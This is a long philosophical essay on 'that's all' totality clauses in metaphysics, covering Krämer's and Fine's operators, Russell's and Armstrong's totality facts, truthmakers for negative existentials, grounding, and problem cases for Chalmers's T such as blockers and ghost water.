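One could object that Jack's longer answer literally rules out coffee, and that he merely suggests otherwise by bringing it up. The openness would then be a matter of pragmatics, or what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. Speakers can usually cancel such suggestions, so Krämer imagines Jack adding that he doesn't mean to leave it open that he had coffee. Krämer thinks one could fairly reply that Jack may not have meant to, but did. This is some evidence that the openness belongs to the literal meaning, although it depends on a judgement about a sentence that hardly anyone would say. Krämer knows of no decisive objection to the pragmatic view and rests his case mainly on the necessary truths.

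Krämer's own account also has an awkward result. On his view, "that's all" excludes any positive states that don't help make the statement true. But the truthmakers of "something exists" plausibly include the entire positive part of the world, since all of it is relevant to there being something. That leaves no positive states to exclude, so "something exists, and that's all" is true. Krämer finds this odd and unhelpful rather than clearly false.

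### A stricter operator, and Fine's response

Metaphysicians often want "p, and that's all" to mean that p captures every positive truth, which "something exists" does not. *That's It!* therefore introduces a second operator, which fuses all the states δ(s) into one truthmaker instead of treating them as alternatives. If these states differ, their fusion is impossible and the statement is false.

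Bill's answer about last night, "I had two or three beers, and that's it", separates the three operators:

| Operator | Bill had two | Bill had three |
|---|---|---|
| Krämer's Δ: the actual world completes at least one truthmaker | True | True |
| Leuenberger's T: the actual world is minimal among all that fit | True | False |
| Krämer's stricter operator: the actual world completes every truthmaker | False | False |

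Δ fits what Bill would ordinarily mean, while the stricter operator fits a notion of weak completeness that requires more than entailing every positive truth. If p is a complete positive description of a world without ghosts, then "p, or p and there are ghosts" also entails every positive truth about that world. But Krämer denies that this disjunction is weakly complete, because it explicitly allows for ghosts.

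*The Logic of Totality*, a University of Glasgow project page, explains why one might want several totality operators in the same language. For example, the 2012 version of T turns a weakly complete description into a strongly complete one, and stating this in a formal language requires separate symbols for the two kinds of completeness.

All these definitions describe the operator from outside, in terms of worlds, states and models. In *The Whole Truth: An Internal Perspective*, Fine (2023) responds to Krämer by considering ways to define the whole truth within the object language, the language under study. Krämer credits Fine with observing that strong completeness can be characterised using only truth and entailment between statements, without singling out the actual world. He adds that Fine stresses the appeal of an operator that is true of a statement exactly when the statement is weakly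 complete, though Fine's version differs slightly from Krämer's.

### "That's all" about one subject

When Jack says "that's all", he is talking about breakfast, so he isn't denying that there are angels or that he had lunch. Krämer handles this by giving δ a second argument, a subject matter m. He represents m as the fusion of all the states that bear on the question, which is usually an impossible state. The subject of a shirt's colour, for example, includes both its being red all over and its being blue all over. The state δ(s,m) contains s, adds nothing positive, and is incompatible with every part of m that it doesn't contain. If m is breakfast, δ(s,m) rules out coffee at breakfast but needn't settle anything about lunch. If m includes every state, the result is the original unrestricted δ.

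A subject can also call for more or less detail. Jack can answer completely without saying how many millilitres of juice he drank, and Krämer accepts that a full theory would also have to include a level of detail.

Linguists who study questions have drawn similar distinctions. A weakly exhaustive answer to "who came to the party?" names everyone who came, and a strongly exhaustive one also makes clear who didn't. In their 1984 work on questions, Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof introduced an operator that makes an answer exhaustive, much as "that's all" does. Not every question needs an exhaustive answer. Someone who asks where to buy an international newspaper will be happy with one shop. Linguists disagree about whether such questions differ from others in meaning or only in what the asker needs.

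Krämer also uses the restricted operator to suggest a definition of "negative", having so far assumed that we can already tell which parts of a state are positive. On this definition, a state is partly negative if it contains a state that results from adding "that's all" to something smaller. The smaller state can be the null state, which is part of every state and contains nothing positive. For example, if the subject is coffee, adding "that's all" to the null state gives the state of there being nothing as far as coffee is concerned. That state is Jack's having had no coffee, so on this definition even an ordinary absence involves a small totality.

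## What makes it true that something does not exist

In truthmaker semantics, the state of Jack's having had no coffee makes it true that he had none. A semantic theory can use such states without deciding whether the world contains them. Likewise, Chalmers's T is a truth in a base, and people can reason with it without believing in an extra thing it describes. But many metaphysicians think that truth depends on what exists, so they want to know what exists that makes "there are no unicorns" true.

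Socrates makes "Socrates exists" true, so he is a truthmaker for it. Jago notes in *The Cost of Truthmaker Maximalism* (2014) that nearly all truthmaker theorists accept necessitation, the condition that a statement's truthmaker couldn't exist while the statement was false. It is hard to see what could meet this condition for "there are no unicorns". No horse, rock or galaxy seems to guarantee it, since each could exist alongside a unicorn.

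George Molnar's paper on the subject, published in 2000, sets out four theses that are each plausible. Cheyne and Pigden, in *Negative Truths from Positive Facts*, start from them:

- The world is everything that exists.
- Everything that exists is positive.
- Some negative claims about the world are true.
- For every true claim about the world, something that exists makes it true.

Together, these claims imply that positive things make negative truths true, which looks wrong. The chairs and people in a room don't seem to guarantee that it contains no hippopotamus.

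Most philosophers give up one of the four theses. Bertrand Russell, David Armstrong and Jago deny that everything is positive. Stephen Mumford denies that there are negative truths. On his view, it is false that there is a hippopotamus in the room, but not true that there isn't one. Cheyne and Pigden call this a desperate remedy. Hugh Mellor and David Lewis deny that every truth has a truthmaker. Cheyne and Pigden keep all four theses and conclude that every negative truth has a positive truthmaker, sometimes one as large as the universe.

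Nobody has a very good definition of "positive". Russell pointed out that grammar doesn't show which sentences are positive, since "he is dead" contains no "not" and "he isn't blind" does. The outstripping test from Chalmers's work sorts sentences, but Molnar's thesis is about things. Cameron (2007), in *How to be a truthmaker maximalist*, doubts that a thing can be positive or negative except in a derivative sense. If a positive thing is one that makes a positive sentence true, then "everything that exists is positive" assumes that nothing makes negative sentences true.

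### Russell's general facts and Wittgenstein's totality

In his 1918 lectures, *The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, Bertrand Russell held that facts make statements true. The simplest are atomic facts, in which one thing has a quality or several things stand in a relation. Atomic facts are also enough to make "and" and "or" statements true. If X is green and heavier than Y, the two facts together make the conjunction true, and either one makes the disjunction true.

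Particular facts aren't enough to make "all men are mortal" true. As Parsons (2015) restates the argument in *Is a metaphysical theory of truthmakers possible?*, the facts that each actual man is mortal could all exist together with an additional man who was immortal. The argument about the coin, the key and the marble had the same form, but it concerned what a list entails, whereas this one concerns what the existence of facts guarantees. Russell concluded that there must be general facts in addition to all the particular ones, though he said he did not know the right analysis of them.

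Russell also accepted negative facts, and recalled that this nearly caused a riot when he lectured at Harvard. Raphael Demos, one of the students there, replied in 1917 that a negative truth holds because some positive truth is incompatible with its opposite. For example, kingfishers aren't yellow because they are blue. Russell answered that incompatibility is itself negative, since two states are incompatible when they *can't* obtain together. Demos would need another positive fact to make it true that blue and yellow are incompatible, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthmakers* (2013) adds that there may be too few positive facts to account for every negative truth, because a liquid can be odourless without having any further quality that rules out a smell.

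Russell's own example was the absence of a hippopotamus from a room. He argued that this absence can't be fully explained by saying that other things, including air, fill every part of the room, because that would bring back a fact of the kind he was trying to avoid. As with the crate full of sand, "every part" is already a small that's-all clause.

In 1911, Ludwig Wittgenstein refused to agree with Russell that there was no rhinoceros in the room. His *Tractatus* (1921) states at 1.1 that the world is the totality of facts, not of things. It adds at 1.11 that the facts, and their being *all* the facts, determine the world, and at 1.12 that the totality of facts also determines what is not the case. "Their being all the facts" looks like a that's-all clause, but it can't be a further fact, because Wittgenstein, unlike Russell, admitted only atomic facts.

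Parsons suggests that Wittgenstein could do without a general fact because the *Tractatus* arguably doesn't allow that there could have been any objects other than the actual ones. If so, there couldn't have been an additional immortal man, as Russell's argument requires. But the number of things in the world would then be a necessary truth, which is a strong claim.

### Armstrong's totality fact

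Armstrong agreed with Russell that there are general facts and tried to say what they consist of. His truthmakers are states of affairs, such as a rose's being red. A totality fact is a state of affairs in which a relation, which Jago writes as Tot, holds between an aggregate of things and a property. The relation holds when the aggregate contains everything that has the property.

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are the permanent members of the UN Security Council. The totality fact is that the aggregate of these five bears Tot to the property of being a permanent member. This fact couldn't exist if there were a sixth permanent member. It therefore makes it true that these five are all the permanent members and that there are no others.

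Tot can also hold between the aggregate of all first-order states of affairs, which are the ordinary ones that don't involve totalling, and the property of being a first-order state of affairs. If there were a unicorn, there would be at least one more such state, for example its having a horn. So this one fact makes it true that there are no unicorns, dodos or hobbits. It also makes local negative truths true, such as that a red rose is not blue, because the rose's being blue would be an additional state of affairs.

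Armstrong also argued that a supporter of negative facts needs a totality fact anyway. Cameron (2005), in *Truthmaker Necessitarianism and Maximalism*, explains this using a world where *a* is F, *b* is G, and that's all. If we add the negative facts that *a* is not G and that *b* is not F, there are four first-order facts, and something has to make it true that there are *only* four. Another first-order fact can't do this, because it would be a fifth and would have to include itself in the total. So the truthmaker has to be higher-order. But a higher-order fact that these are all the first-order facts makes the two negative facts unnecessary.

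The totality fact seems to start a regress. It is itself a fact, so the original aggregate didn't include all the facts, and we seem to need a third-order fact, then a fourth. Armstrong replied that the further ones exist automatically, given the second-order one, and are "no addition of being". Lewis and others found this hard to accept, because a thing that has to exist still exists. Cameron gives Armstrong a better answer. There can only ever be one second-order fact of this kind, so no further fact has to guarantee that it is the only one, and the regress need not begin.

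Molnar thought that a totality fact is itself a negative fact, since it amounts to "no more facts". Armstrong admitted that totalling involves negation, because it sets a limit. His theory therefore reduces the number of negative facts but does not eliminate negation.

Parsons raises a more technical problem about aggregates. Suppose there are exactly eight tin cubes in the world, each a metre wide, and someone stacks them to make a cube two metres wide. There are now nine tin cubes, but their aggregate is the same tin as before, so the same totality fact should still exist. That fact therefore can't have made it true that there were only eight. Using a class of cubes instead of an aggregate would solve this, since the larger cube is a new member, but Parsons notes that using classes causes trouble elsewhere in Armstrong's system.

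Parsons's main objection applies to any theory of general facts. When Armstrong explains why a rose's being red makes "the rose is red" true, he can point to what the fact contains, the rose and redness. But no description of what a thing is like can entail that *something else* doesn't exist, so Armstrong needs a law that if a totality fact exists, there is nothing further. Parsons replies that one could equally well propose such a law for a fact made up of the Eiffel Tower and the colour red. His argument assumes that a good explanation has to entail what it explains, which philosophers who believe in a special metaphysical kind of explanation would reject. Still, calling a relation "totalling" doesn't explain how it rules out the existence of anything further.

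### One limit or many absences

Armstrong's supporters say that totality facts are at least better than a separate absence for every missing thing. One of their reasons appeals to Plato's test, which counts a thing as real if it can affect something or be affected. In *Something Negative about Totality Facts*, Raimondi (2023) discusses Matthew Tugby's example of someone who touches a live wire carrying 100 milliamperes and survives with burns, because only a current above 100 would kill. It seems to matter causally that the current was 100 *and no more*.

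Raimondi replies that absences make a difference in the same way. A plant that dies from lack of water would have lived with more. If making this sort of difference is enough to be real, absences pass the test too. If a fact needs causal powers of its own, the totality fact has only those of the positive facts it contains, since "no more" adds no power to the wire. So the test doesn't favour totality facts over absences on either reading.

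Raimondi also doubts that the positive part of the totality fact helps to explain the person's survival. A current of 100 milliamperes includes one of 99, which would also have burned the person without killing them. More simply, a fatal current of 200 milliamperes also includes 100, so the fact that 100 flowed can explain the survival only if no more flowed. The explanation therefore depends on the negative part. This seems right, and it undermines the idea that a partly negative fact is more acceptable than a fully negative one.

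Raimondi's argument about economy is less convincing. Suppose an office contains only a chair, a desk and a lamp. The totality fact is that the facts about these are all the facts about the office. Raimondi objects that this doesn't guarantee that none of those facts is the presence of a red carpet, so Armstrong would also need a negative fact about the carpet, another about a giraffe, and so on. But the totality fact contains particular facts, such as the chair's being there. If the chair's positive features settle whether it is a carpet, Armstrong still needs only one totality fact.

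Jago thinks Tot doesn't work even on its own terms. Let *s* be the sum of all facts. Since *s* contains every fact, there should be a totality fact that *s* bears Tot to the property of being a fact. This totality fact is itself a fact, so it is part of *s*. But *s* is one of its constituents, so *s* is also part of it. Two different things can't each be part of the other, so there is no such totality fact. Armstrong can avoid this problem by using only first-order facts. Jago finds this ad hoc, because Tot was supposed to hold whenever a sum contains everything with a given property.

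Jago prefers negative facts. Armstrong already needs an unexplained way of combining a rose and redness into the fact that the rose is red, because both could exist without the rose being red. Jago and Stephen Barker add a second way of combining them, which produces the fact that the rose *lacks* redness. Similarly, "there is no hippo in this room" is made true by the fact that the property of being a hippo in this room lacks the property of having an instance.

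Jago's account gives each negative truth a truthmaker that is about the right thing. C. B. Martin had complained that Armstrong's single totality fact does not, since what makes it true that a car's engine has no oil is surely different from what makes it true that there are no dodos. But there are endlessly many ways for things not to be, so Jago needs endlessly many negative facts. He also needs the property of being a unicorn to exist even though nothing has it, whereas Armstrong thought that properties exist only in the things that have them.

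Lewis objected to all such entities because he held, following David Hume, that any two distinct things could exist together. A totality fact, or an absence of unicorns, is distinct from every possible unicorn, yet it supposedly cannot exist alongside one.

### The whole world as truthmaker

Cheyne and Pigden think that Russell went wrong by confusing facts with descriptions of them. Their example is room S223, where they gave their paper on 4 July 2005. No list of what was in the room entails that there was no hippopotamus. But the room *as it actually was* that day is a large fact, which they name without describing. If there had been a hippopotamus in the room, a different fact would have existed instead. So the fact guarantees that there was no hippopotamus, even though a description of it doesn't entail this.

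Cheyne and Pigden say that the universe as it actually is makes it true that there are no unicorns. They accept such a large truthmaker because every part of the universe has to be free of unicorns. Parsons pointed out an odd consequence. If "as it actually is" includes relations such as the distance between Pigden's left thumbnail and the president's desk in the White House, then the thumbnail as it actually is makes it true that the desk exists. Cheyne and Pigden accept this but call it banal, since smaller and more interesting truthmakers are usually available.

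Parsons agrees with Cheyne and Pigden that an office couldn't be arranged exactly as it is and also contain a unicorn. But our universe could be exactly as it is inside while a second, unconnected universe contained unicorns. So how our universe is inside guarantees only that there are no unicorns *in it*. Cheyne and Pigden could count being the only universe as part of how our universe actually is, but that puts "and that's all" back into the truthmaker.

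Cameron's 2007 paper deals with this by claiming that the world has all its features essentially. On this view, there could still have been unicorns, but then a different world would have existed, rather than this one in a different state. If a larger world contained a perfect copy of ours plus some unicorns, the copy wouldn't be our world either, because our world is by its nature the biggest thing there is and the copy would be only a part.

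Cameron thinks this also answers Lewis. On his version, Hume's principle requires that *duplicates* of any two things could exist together. A duplicate of an absence of unicorns would presumably still be an absence of unicorns, so it couldn't exist alongside a unicorn. But a duplicate of the world needn't be a world, so it could exist alongside a unicorn as part of something bigger.

Saenz (2014) identifies a problem with this solution in *The World and Truth About What is Not*. For the world to exclude unicorns, its essence has to include *not being part of anything bigger*. This is a negative property, much like the "no more" in a totality fact. It also makes no difference to what the world is like inside, as the duplicate shows, and elsewhere Cameron treats a property as suspicious for that reason. Any property that distinguishes our world from its duplicate will have the same fault, because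 the two are alike inside. Cameron described the view in 2005 as coherent but "rather gratuitous essentialism", and Saenz notes that he later seems to have dropped it.

Jago adds that the world is a poor truthmaker for local truths. The truth of "There are no Vulcans in Sydney" should depend on Sydney, not London. He also asks what entitles Cameron to his claim about essences. Someone could just as easily say that the whole past, up to some moment, is essentially as it is and can't exist unless every actual truth holds. The past would then make it true that there are no Vulcans anywhere, which is absurd.

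Jonathan Schaffer also concludes that the world is the truthmaker, but by a different argument. He thinks that the world is the one fundamental concrete object, on which all its parts depend, and that only fundamental things are truthmakers. A universe with an added dragon would be a different fundamental object, so "there are no dragons" can't change its truth value unless the fundamental object changes. Saenz replies that Schaffer's arguments concern only the material cosmos, so they give no reason to think that it makes "there are no Cartesian egos" (immaterial minds) true. This matters because a physical description fails to exclude such minds, just as it fails to exclude angels.

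### True because nothing makes it false

Lewis thought it was a mistake to start by looking for something that makes a negative existential true. On the face of it, "there are no unicorns" is true because certain things don't exist. It lacks a falsemaker, meaning something whose existence would make it false. John Bigelow had already proposed a principle that allows for this, which says that a truth could be false only if something existed that doesn't, or if something that does exist didn't. "There are no dragons" satisfies the principle because there would have to be a dragon for it to be false. Truth still depends on what exists, but not every truth needs something whose existence makes it true.

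In 2005, Cameron defended a similar view using the example of a football match between two groups of philosophers in St Andrews. The moral philosophers won by five goals to four. To win, they had to score five goals while the other side scored only four, and they didn't also have to produce an "and that's all the goals" entity. But the nine goals alone don't guarantee the result, because the losers could have scored two more. For truths of this kind, Cameron therefore gave up necessitation, the principle that the existence of a truthmaker guarantees the truth.

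The possibility of nothing existing also seems to count directly against the view that every truth has a truthmaker. If there had been nothing, "nothing exists" would have been true, but it couldn't have had a truthmaker, because a truthmaker would have been something. Anyone who insists on a truthmaker for every truth has to deny that there could have been nothing, as Armstrong did.

Martin objected that "there is no falsemaker" is another negative existential, so it can't explain why negative existentials need no truthmakers. Lewis agreed that "there are no unicorns because there are no unicorns" explains nothing, but he didn't consider this a fault, because saying that "there is a cat" is true because there is a cat also explains little.

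By 2007 Cameron had changed his mind and thought that exempting negative truths was arbitrary, because if some truths can do without truthmakers, it is unclear why others can't. Armstrong had used truthmakers to criticise Gilbert Ryle, who explained beliefs in terms of what people would say if asked, without positing anything in them that made this so. Ryle could escape this criticism if he could reply that such truths don't need truthmakers. But Bigelow's principle still rules out this reply, even though it lets "there are no unicorns" be true without a truthmaker. If two worlds differ in what someone would say, they must also differ in what exists, so the truth about what the person would say depends on what exists.

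Cheyne and Pigden point out that many truths are partly negative. In an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, someone orders potatoes from a grocer, receives them, and so owes the grocer money. The debt depends on the order and the delivery, but also on nothing having cancelled it, as would happen if an admirer secretly paid the bill. If only positive truths have truthmakers that guarantee them, then few truths about debts, promises and marriages have such truthmakers. Someone on Lewis's side can accept this. The order and the delivery exist, nothing cancels the debt, and it is unclear what a further entity would add.

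Jago has a stronger example, "Anna knows that Vulcans do not exist." This looks positive because it is about Anna, so a philosopher who exempts only negative truths should give it a truthmaker. But nobody can know a falsehood, so by necessitation, whatever makes it true that Anna knows this must also guarantee that there are no Vulcans. The exemption was supposed to avoid just that sort of entity. The natural reply is that knowledge is mixed, like the debt, because it depends partly on Anna's belief and evidence, which exist, and partly on there being no Vulcans. Jago's argument works only if "Anna knows" counts as wholly positive, and since it implies a negative existential, there is good reason to think it doesn't.

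### Grounds for universal truths

Some philosophers prefer to ask which facts *ground* others, meaning which facts make others hold without causing them. A sweater's being maroon grounds its being red. This approach doesn't require a special thing that makes each sentence true, but Russell's problem still arises. If every man is mortal, the facts about each man seem to help ground the general fact, but they aren't enough on their own.

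Amijee (2021) argues in *Something from Nothing* that the missing part is a totality fact and that this fact has no further ground. In the world of the coin, the key and the marble, for example, "there are no angels" needs its instances, that none of the three is an angel, and domain closure, the fact that everything is one of the three.

That fact is universal too, so its instances should ground it. They are that *a* is *a*, *b* or *c*, and likewise for the other two. These are trivial and would hold even if there were a fourth thing, so we need to add that *a*, *b* and *c* are everything. But this is the fact we were trying to ground, so it would have to help ground itself. Amijee finds that implausible and concludes that totality facts are fundamental. On this view, the negative existential "there is nothing besides *a*, *b* and *c*" is fundamental, although "there are no angels" is not.

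Amijee argues that at least some negative existentials aren't redundant, though many people feel that the positive facts already settle them. On their view, after creating penguins and sharks, God wouldn't have had to do anything further to ensure there were no centaurs. This story supports Amijee more than it seems to, because God also has to stop creating, and a list of everything God made doesn't include the fact that God stopped.

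Another way out relies on an ambiguity in "grounded in nothing". A fact might have no ground, or it might be what Kit Fine calls zero-grounded, meaning it has a ground consisting of zero facts, much as adding up no numbers gives zero. Muñoz proposes that nonexistence is zero-grounded, so it has an explanation and isn't fundamental. But grounds are supposed to guarantee what they ground. A ground of zero facts is there however the world turns out, so if it guaranteed that there are no unicorns, there couldn't have been any. Anyone who accepts the proposal has to deny that grounds guarantee what they ground, at least for contingent truths.

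De Rizzo (2020), in *The Ground of All Negative Existential Truths*, stays closer to Russell. On the natural proposal, the truth that the planet Vulcan doesn't exist has two grounds: a truth affirming that each existing thing exists, and the truth that these are all the things there are. De Rizzo raises three objections to straightforward versions of this proposal and revises it so that several truths can be grounded together, whereas most accounts ground them one at a time. The usual rules probably need some revision anyway, since Genco, Poggiolesi and Rossi (2021), in *Grounding, Quantifiers, and Paradoxes*, report that all the grounding principles so far proposed for "every" and "some" are vulnerable to paradoxes. But "these are all" is itself a negative existential, because it means that nothing else exists. If Amijee is right that it can't help to ground itself, De Rizzo's proposal can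 account for the truths that Vulcan and unicorns don't exist, but not for the truth that nothing else does.

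## Where the clause fails or proves too much

A philosopher can use T without deciding what in the world makes it true. But T must still pick out the right worlds, and in some cases it picks out none, or several that differ in ways it was meant to settle. Some critics worry instead that T presupposes what a base is supposed to explain.

### Descriptions with no smallest world

Suppose someone describes a world of stars scattered through ordinary three-dimensional space by saying "there are infinitely many stars, and that's all". This is true only if the world is minimal among worlds with infinitely many stars. But one can always remove some stars and still have infinitely many, so no such world is minimal.

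Removing one star doesn't always leave a world that the original outstrips. Suppose identical stars stand in an endless row, one light year apart, with a first star and no last. Removing the first star leaves a perfect copy of the original row. Removing every second star is enough, because the remaining stars are two light years apart. The original row contains a copy of this thinner row, but the thinner row contains no copy of the original, so the original outstrips it.

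A similar argument works for any other arrangement. Let *d* be the distance between two of the stars. At most four points in space can all be exactly *d* from one another, so by Ramsey's theorem one can choose infinitely many of the stars with no two exactly *d* apart. A world with only those stars fits the description and contains no copy of the original.

So "there are infinitely many stars, and that's all" is true in no world of this kind, and anyone who adds it to a base can derive both that there are angels and that there aren't. The version of T about positive truths also fails, because "there are two stars exactly *d* apart" is a positive truth about the original world that the description doesn't imply.

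T can't supply positive truths that a description leaves out, so the remedy is to say more about the stars. Every world that fits "there is an endless row of identical stars, one light year apart" is or contains a copy of the row, so this description is weakly complete and adding T is safe.

Definitions of physicalism that use minimal worlds have the same weakness. If our physics necessitated infinitely many ghosts without determining which ones, there might be no minimal physical duplicate of our world. Jackson's definition would then count physicalism as vacuously true, as it did with inverted spectra. According to *A note on the definition of physicalism*, Stephan Leuenberger's 2008 paper *Ceteris Paribus Physicalism* assumes that there are minimal duplicates. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary cases, but the definition of outstripping doesn't guarantee it.

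### Worlds that contain copies of each other

Another invented case has the opposite problem, because too many worlds are minimal. The case involves a world containing only uniform matter, which fills a line that has a starting point and runs forever in one direction. The matter might include the starting point (the closed world) or every point except that one (the open world).

Removing the endpoint from the closed world leaves a copy of the open world. Discarding everything in the open world before the point one metre along, but keeping that point, leaves a copy of the closed world. Each world contains a copy of the other as a proper part, so neither outstrips the other. But they aren't copies of each other, because only the closed world has a first point of matter.

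The description "there is matter of this kind filling a half-line" omits the endpoint. Both worlds fit it and both are minimal, so adding T doesn't settle whether the matter has a first point.

The proof that T turns a weakly complete description into a strongly complete one assumed that this never happens. Whether the result fails depends on what "positive" means. Chalmers, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, counts a truth as positive if it holds in all worlds that contain a duplicate of ours. Every world that fits the half-line description contains a copy of the open world, so by that standard the description implies every positive truth about the open world. The description is therefore weakly complete, and T is true, but together they don't settle whether there is an endpoint, so the result fails.

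The definition of "positive" in terms of outstripping gives a different answer. The statement "this world is a copy of the open world or outstrips it" counts as positive, because anything that outstrips a world where it is true also outstrips the open world. The statement is true in the open world and false in the closed one, and the half-line description doesn't imply it, so on this definition the description was never weakly complete. The proof also no longer needs its assumption. Any world that fits a weakly complete description of ours must be a copy of our world or outstrip it, and a world that outstrips ours isn't minimal.

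This rescue is a little too technical to be satisfying. Positive truths were supposed to be the ones that no addition could make false, but adding a single point of matter to the open world makes this one false.

The problem seems to require an extremely uniform world. If there is a marble one metre before the place where the matter begins, cutting the open world further along does not produce a copy of the closed one, because the marble would be too far from the cut. The closed world then outstrips the open one, and T excludes the endpoint, as it should. A physical description that states what there is at every point of space would also settle whether there is matter at the endpoint. The case is a problem for a general theorem about T, but probably not for applying T to our universe.

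### Extra properties

A ghost is an extra thing, and we can imagine removing it. The undetectable glow on a coin is harder to remove, because it may not add any parts to the coin. As the University of Glasgow project noted, outstripping gives the right results only if some properties, but not all, count as parts of the things that have them.

If no properties count as parts, a world with a glowing coin doesn't contain a copy of a world with a dull coin, or vice versa. Both worlds can therefore be minimal, so P and T together allow the glow.

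Switching to positive truths makes things worse, because it makes the base contradictory, whereas the other version of T lets the glow in. "There is a coin that glows" stays true however many further objects one adds. So does "there is a coin that doesn't glow", since adding a glow to an existing coin no longer counts as an addition. One of these statements is true in any world with a coin, but P implies neither. So there is a positive truth that P doesn't imply, and T is false.

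Some philosophers believe in tropes, which are particular instances of properties, such as this coin's own roundness. They can treat the glow as a trope and as a part of the coin, provided that a dull coin's *lack* of a glow isn't a trope too. That condition raises the old difficulty of separating positive from negative, now for properties. The Glasgow project set out to examine the assumption against theories of properties, parts and duplicates, and to look for alternatives.

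The difficulty matters because many dualists think of experiences as nonphysical properties of ordinary people, more like the glow than like ghosts. If such properties aren't parts, our world doesn't contain a copy of a zombie world. The T that goes with P alone could then be true even if our experiences were over and above the physical.

### Blockers

Subtraction also fails if removing one thing brings something else into existence. In *Blocking Definitions of Materialism*, Hawthorne (2002) introduced blockers, a kind of immaterial addition that earlier writers had overlooked, and used them to examine three definitions of materialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience Physicalism* describes a world where a physical condition guarantees pain unless the person also has a further property, B. *A note on the definition of physicalism* describes a kind angel whose spell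 stops anyone from feeling pain but leaves everything physical unchanged.

Let p be the physical facts, m the fact that someone is in pain, and b the presence of a blocker. Only two worlds with p are possible, {p,m} and {p,b}. The world {p} is impossible because pain follows if nothing blocks it, and {p,m,b} is impossible because the blocker prevents the pain. Neither {p,m} nor {p,b} outstrips the other, so both are minimal. P and T therefore don't imply that there is no blocker. The derivation of "there are no angels" relied on the assumption that removing an angel leaves a smaller world, but removing the blocker would also add the pain.

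Adding Q to the base solves the problem for a world without blockers, since Q includes the pain and only {p,m} fits. The problem remains if {p,b} is the actual world and Q lists only the experiences people actually have, because {p,m} and {p,b} then both fit P and Q, and both are minimal. The version of T about positive truths is false in {p,b}, because "there is a blocker" is a positive truth that the rest of the base doesn't imply. This seems right, since a base for such a world should include that truth.

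The mere possibility of blockers may refute physicalism. Suppose our world is {p,m}. Many people would say that physicalism is false, because the physical facts produce pain only if nothing outside physics interferes. But Jackson's definition seems to make physicalism true, since a minimal physical duplicate has no blocker and so has the pain. Chalmers's 1996 definition avoids this by requiring *every* physical duplicate of our world to share all its positive features. The duplicate {p,b} lacks the pain, so physicalism is false on this definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the right response as an open question.

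Leuenberger (2008) accepts that physicalism is compatible with blockers, since the physical facts need only suffice for the mental ones other things being equal. He uses this to answer the zombie argument. He argues that when people think they are conceiving of a world physically like ours but without consciousness, they are conceiving of one where something nonphysical prevents consciousness. Because that world contains something extra, it isn't a zombie world and doesn't threaten physicalism.

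His argument requires {p,b} to count as bigger than {p,m}. He proposes that one world is less than or equal to another if all the fundamental facts of the first also hold in the second. If pain isn't a fundamental fact, {p,b} has all the fundamental facts of {p,m} and at least one more.

*A note on the definition of physicalism* raises an objection from inverted spectra. If experiences aren't fundamental, our world and a colour-inverted copy have the same fundamental facts, so each is less than or equal to the other even though they differ. This breaks the rule that two different things in this kind of ordering can't each be less than or equal to the other. If experiences are fundamental, the ordering obeys this rule, but {p,b} is no longer bigger than {p,m}, because {p,b} lacks the fundamental fact of pain.

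Leuenberger may be able to avoid this problem, because he assumes that any two distinct worlds differ in some fundamental fact. On that assumption, if experiences aren't fundamental, the inverted world is impossible and can't break the rule. Blocker worlds remain possible, because the blocker itself is a fundamental difference. But one then has to know whether experiences are fundamental before comparing the worlds, and dualists and physicalists disagree about that. For his reply to the zombie argument, Leuenberger also needs some reason to think that people who imagine zombies are imagining blockers, since the usual zombie story doesn't include any.

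### Does T assume what it should explain?

Chalmers wants to show that every truth follows from PQTI. But in the 2012 version, T itself states that every positive truth follows a priori from PQI, which is most of what he wants to show, so he may seem to have put his conclusion into the base.

Anyone could do the same with a much poorer base. Suppose someone takes "there is a coin" and adds "every positive truth follows from there being a coin". If both were true, the base would be weakly complete and T would supply the remaining truths. But the added sentence is false in any world that also contains a key. So adding T doesn't automatically make a base complete, since one still has to show that T is true. Chalmers uses the Cosmoscope to argue that T is true for PQI, and the objection is fair only if that argument fails.

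One way the clause can fail involves nonphysical rivals to familiar physical things. Balog's *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (2012) recounts Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker's example of "ghost water", a nonphysical stuff that exists alongside H2O and plays all the same causal roles. Balog replies that "water" would refer to both in such a world. Even so, concluding that water is H2O *and nothing else* requires ruling out ghost water first, and that takes T or something like it.

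*Constructing the World. by David Chalmers* (2013), a review in the journal *Philosophy*, raises a similar problem with "ghost heat" and finds that Chalmers's discussion of it doesn't solve the problem. The review also compares T to Armstrong's single totality fact, in contrast to Russell's many negative facts. One clause is far more economical than separately denying ghost water, ghost heat and every other rival, as long as it excludes them all.

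DeRosset doubts that T does, because the claim that caloric fluid exists is neither positive nor anti-positive. Caloric fluid is his imaginary rival to molecular energy. In one version of the case, capsaicin attracts the fluid, which would explain why hot sauce and muscle balm feel hot.

DeRosset thinks scientists could rule out things like caloric fluid because they were entitled to assume that the causal links between temperature and its effects are simple. Chalmers suggests that PQTI describes a simple world and therefore implies that the world is simple. But PQI plus caloric fluid, with a that's-all clause for the longer list, would also describe a fairly simple world. The reasoner needs the narrower claim about temperature, which has the same defect as the claim about caloric fluid. Adding the fluid could make the temperature claim false. If the claim were already false, adding a vast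 number of simple causal links could make it true by reducing the complicated ones to an insignificant anomaly.

The minimal-worlds version of T might do better here, because a world with caloric fluid seems to contain a copy of a world without it. But the fluid is supposed to carry the influence of molecules on thermometers and skin. Without it, the remaining things would affect each other directly, so it isn't obvious that they would still be a perfect copy of what was there before. DeRosset leaves open that another version of T could succeed.

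### Truths that mix vocabularies

Nobody can check every positive truth individually, so Chalmers sorts words into families, such as mathematical, moral and social terms, and argues for each family that its truths follow from the base. Leuenberger shows in *Structural problems for reductionism* (2019) that this procedure can miss sentences that combine words from different families.

In one of his examples, one world contains just a black square and a grey circle, and another contains just a black circle and a grey square. Someone who has only colour words can truly report of both worlds that there are two things, one black and one grey. Someone who has only shape words can truly report of both that there is one square and one circle. Only a sentence that combines colour and shape, such as the positive sentence "there is a black square", distinguishes them. So if a base contained all the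 colour truths and all the shape truths but none that combined them, its T would be false.

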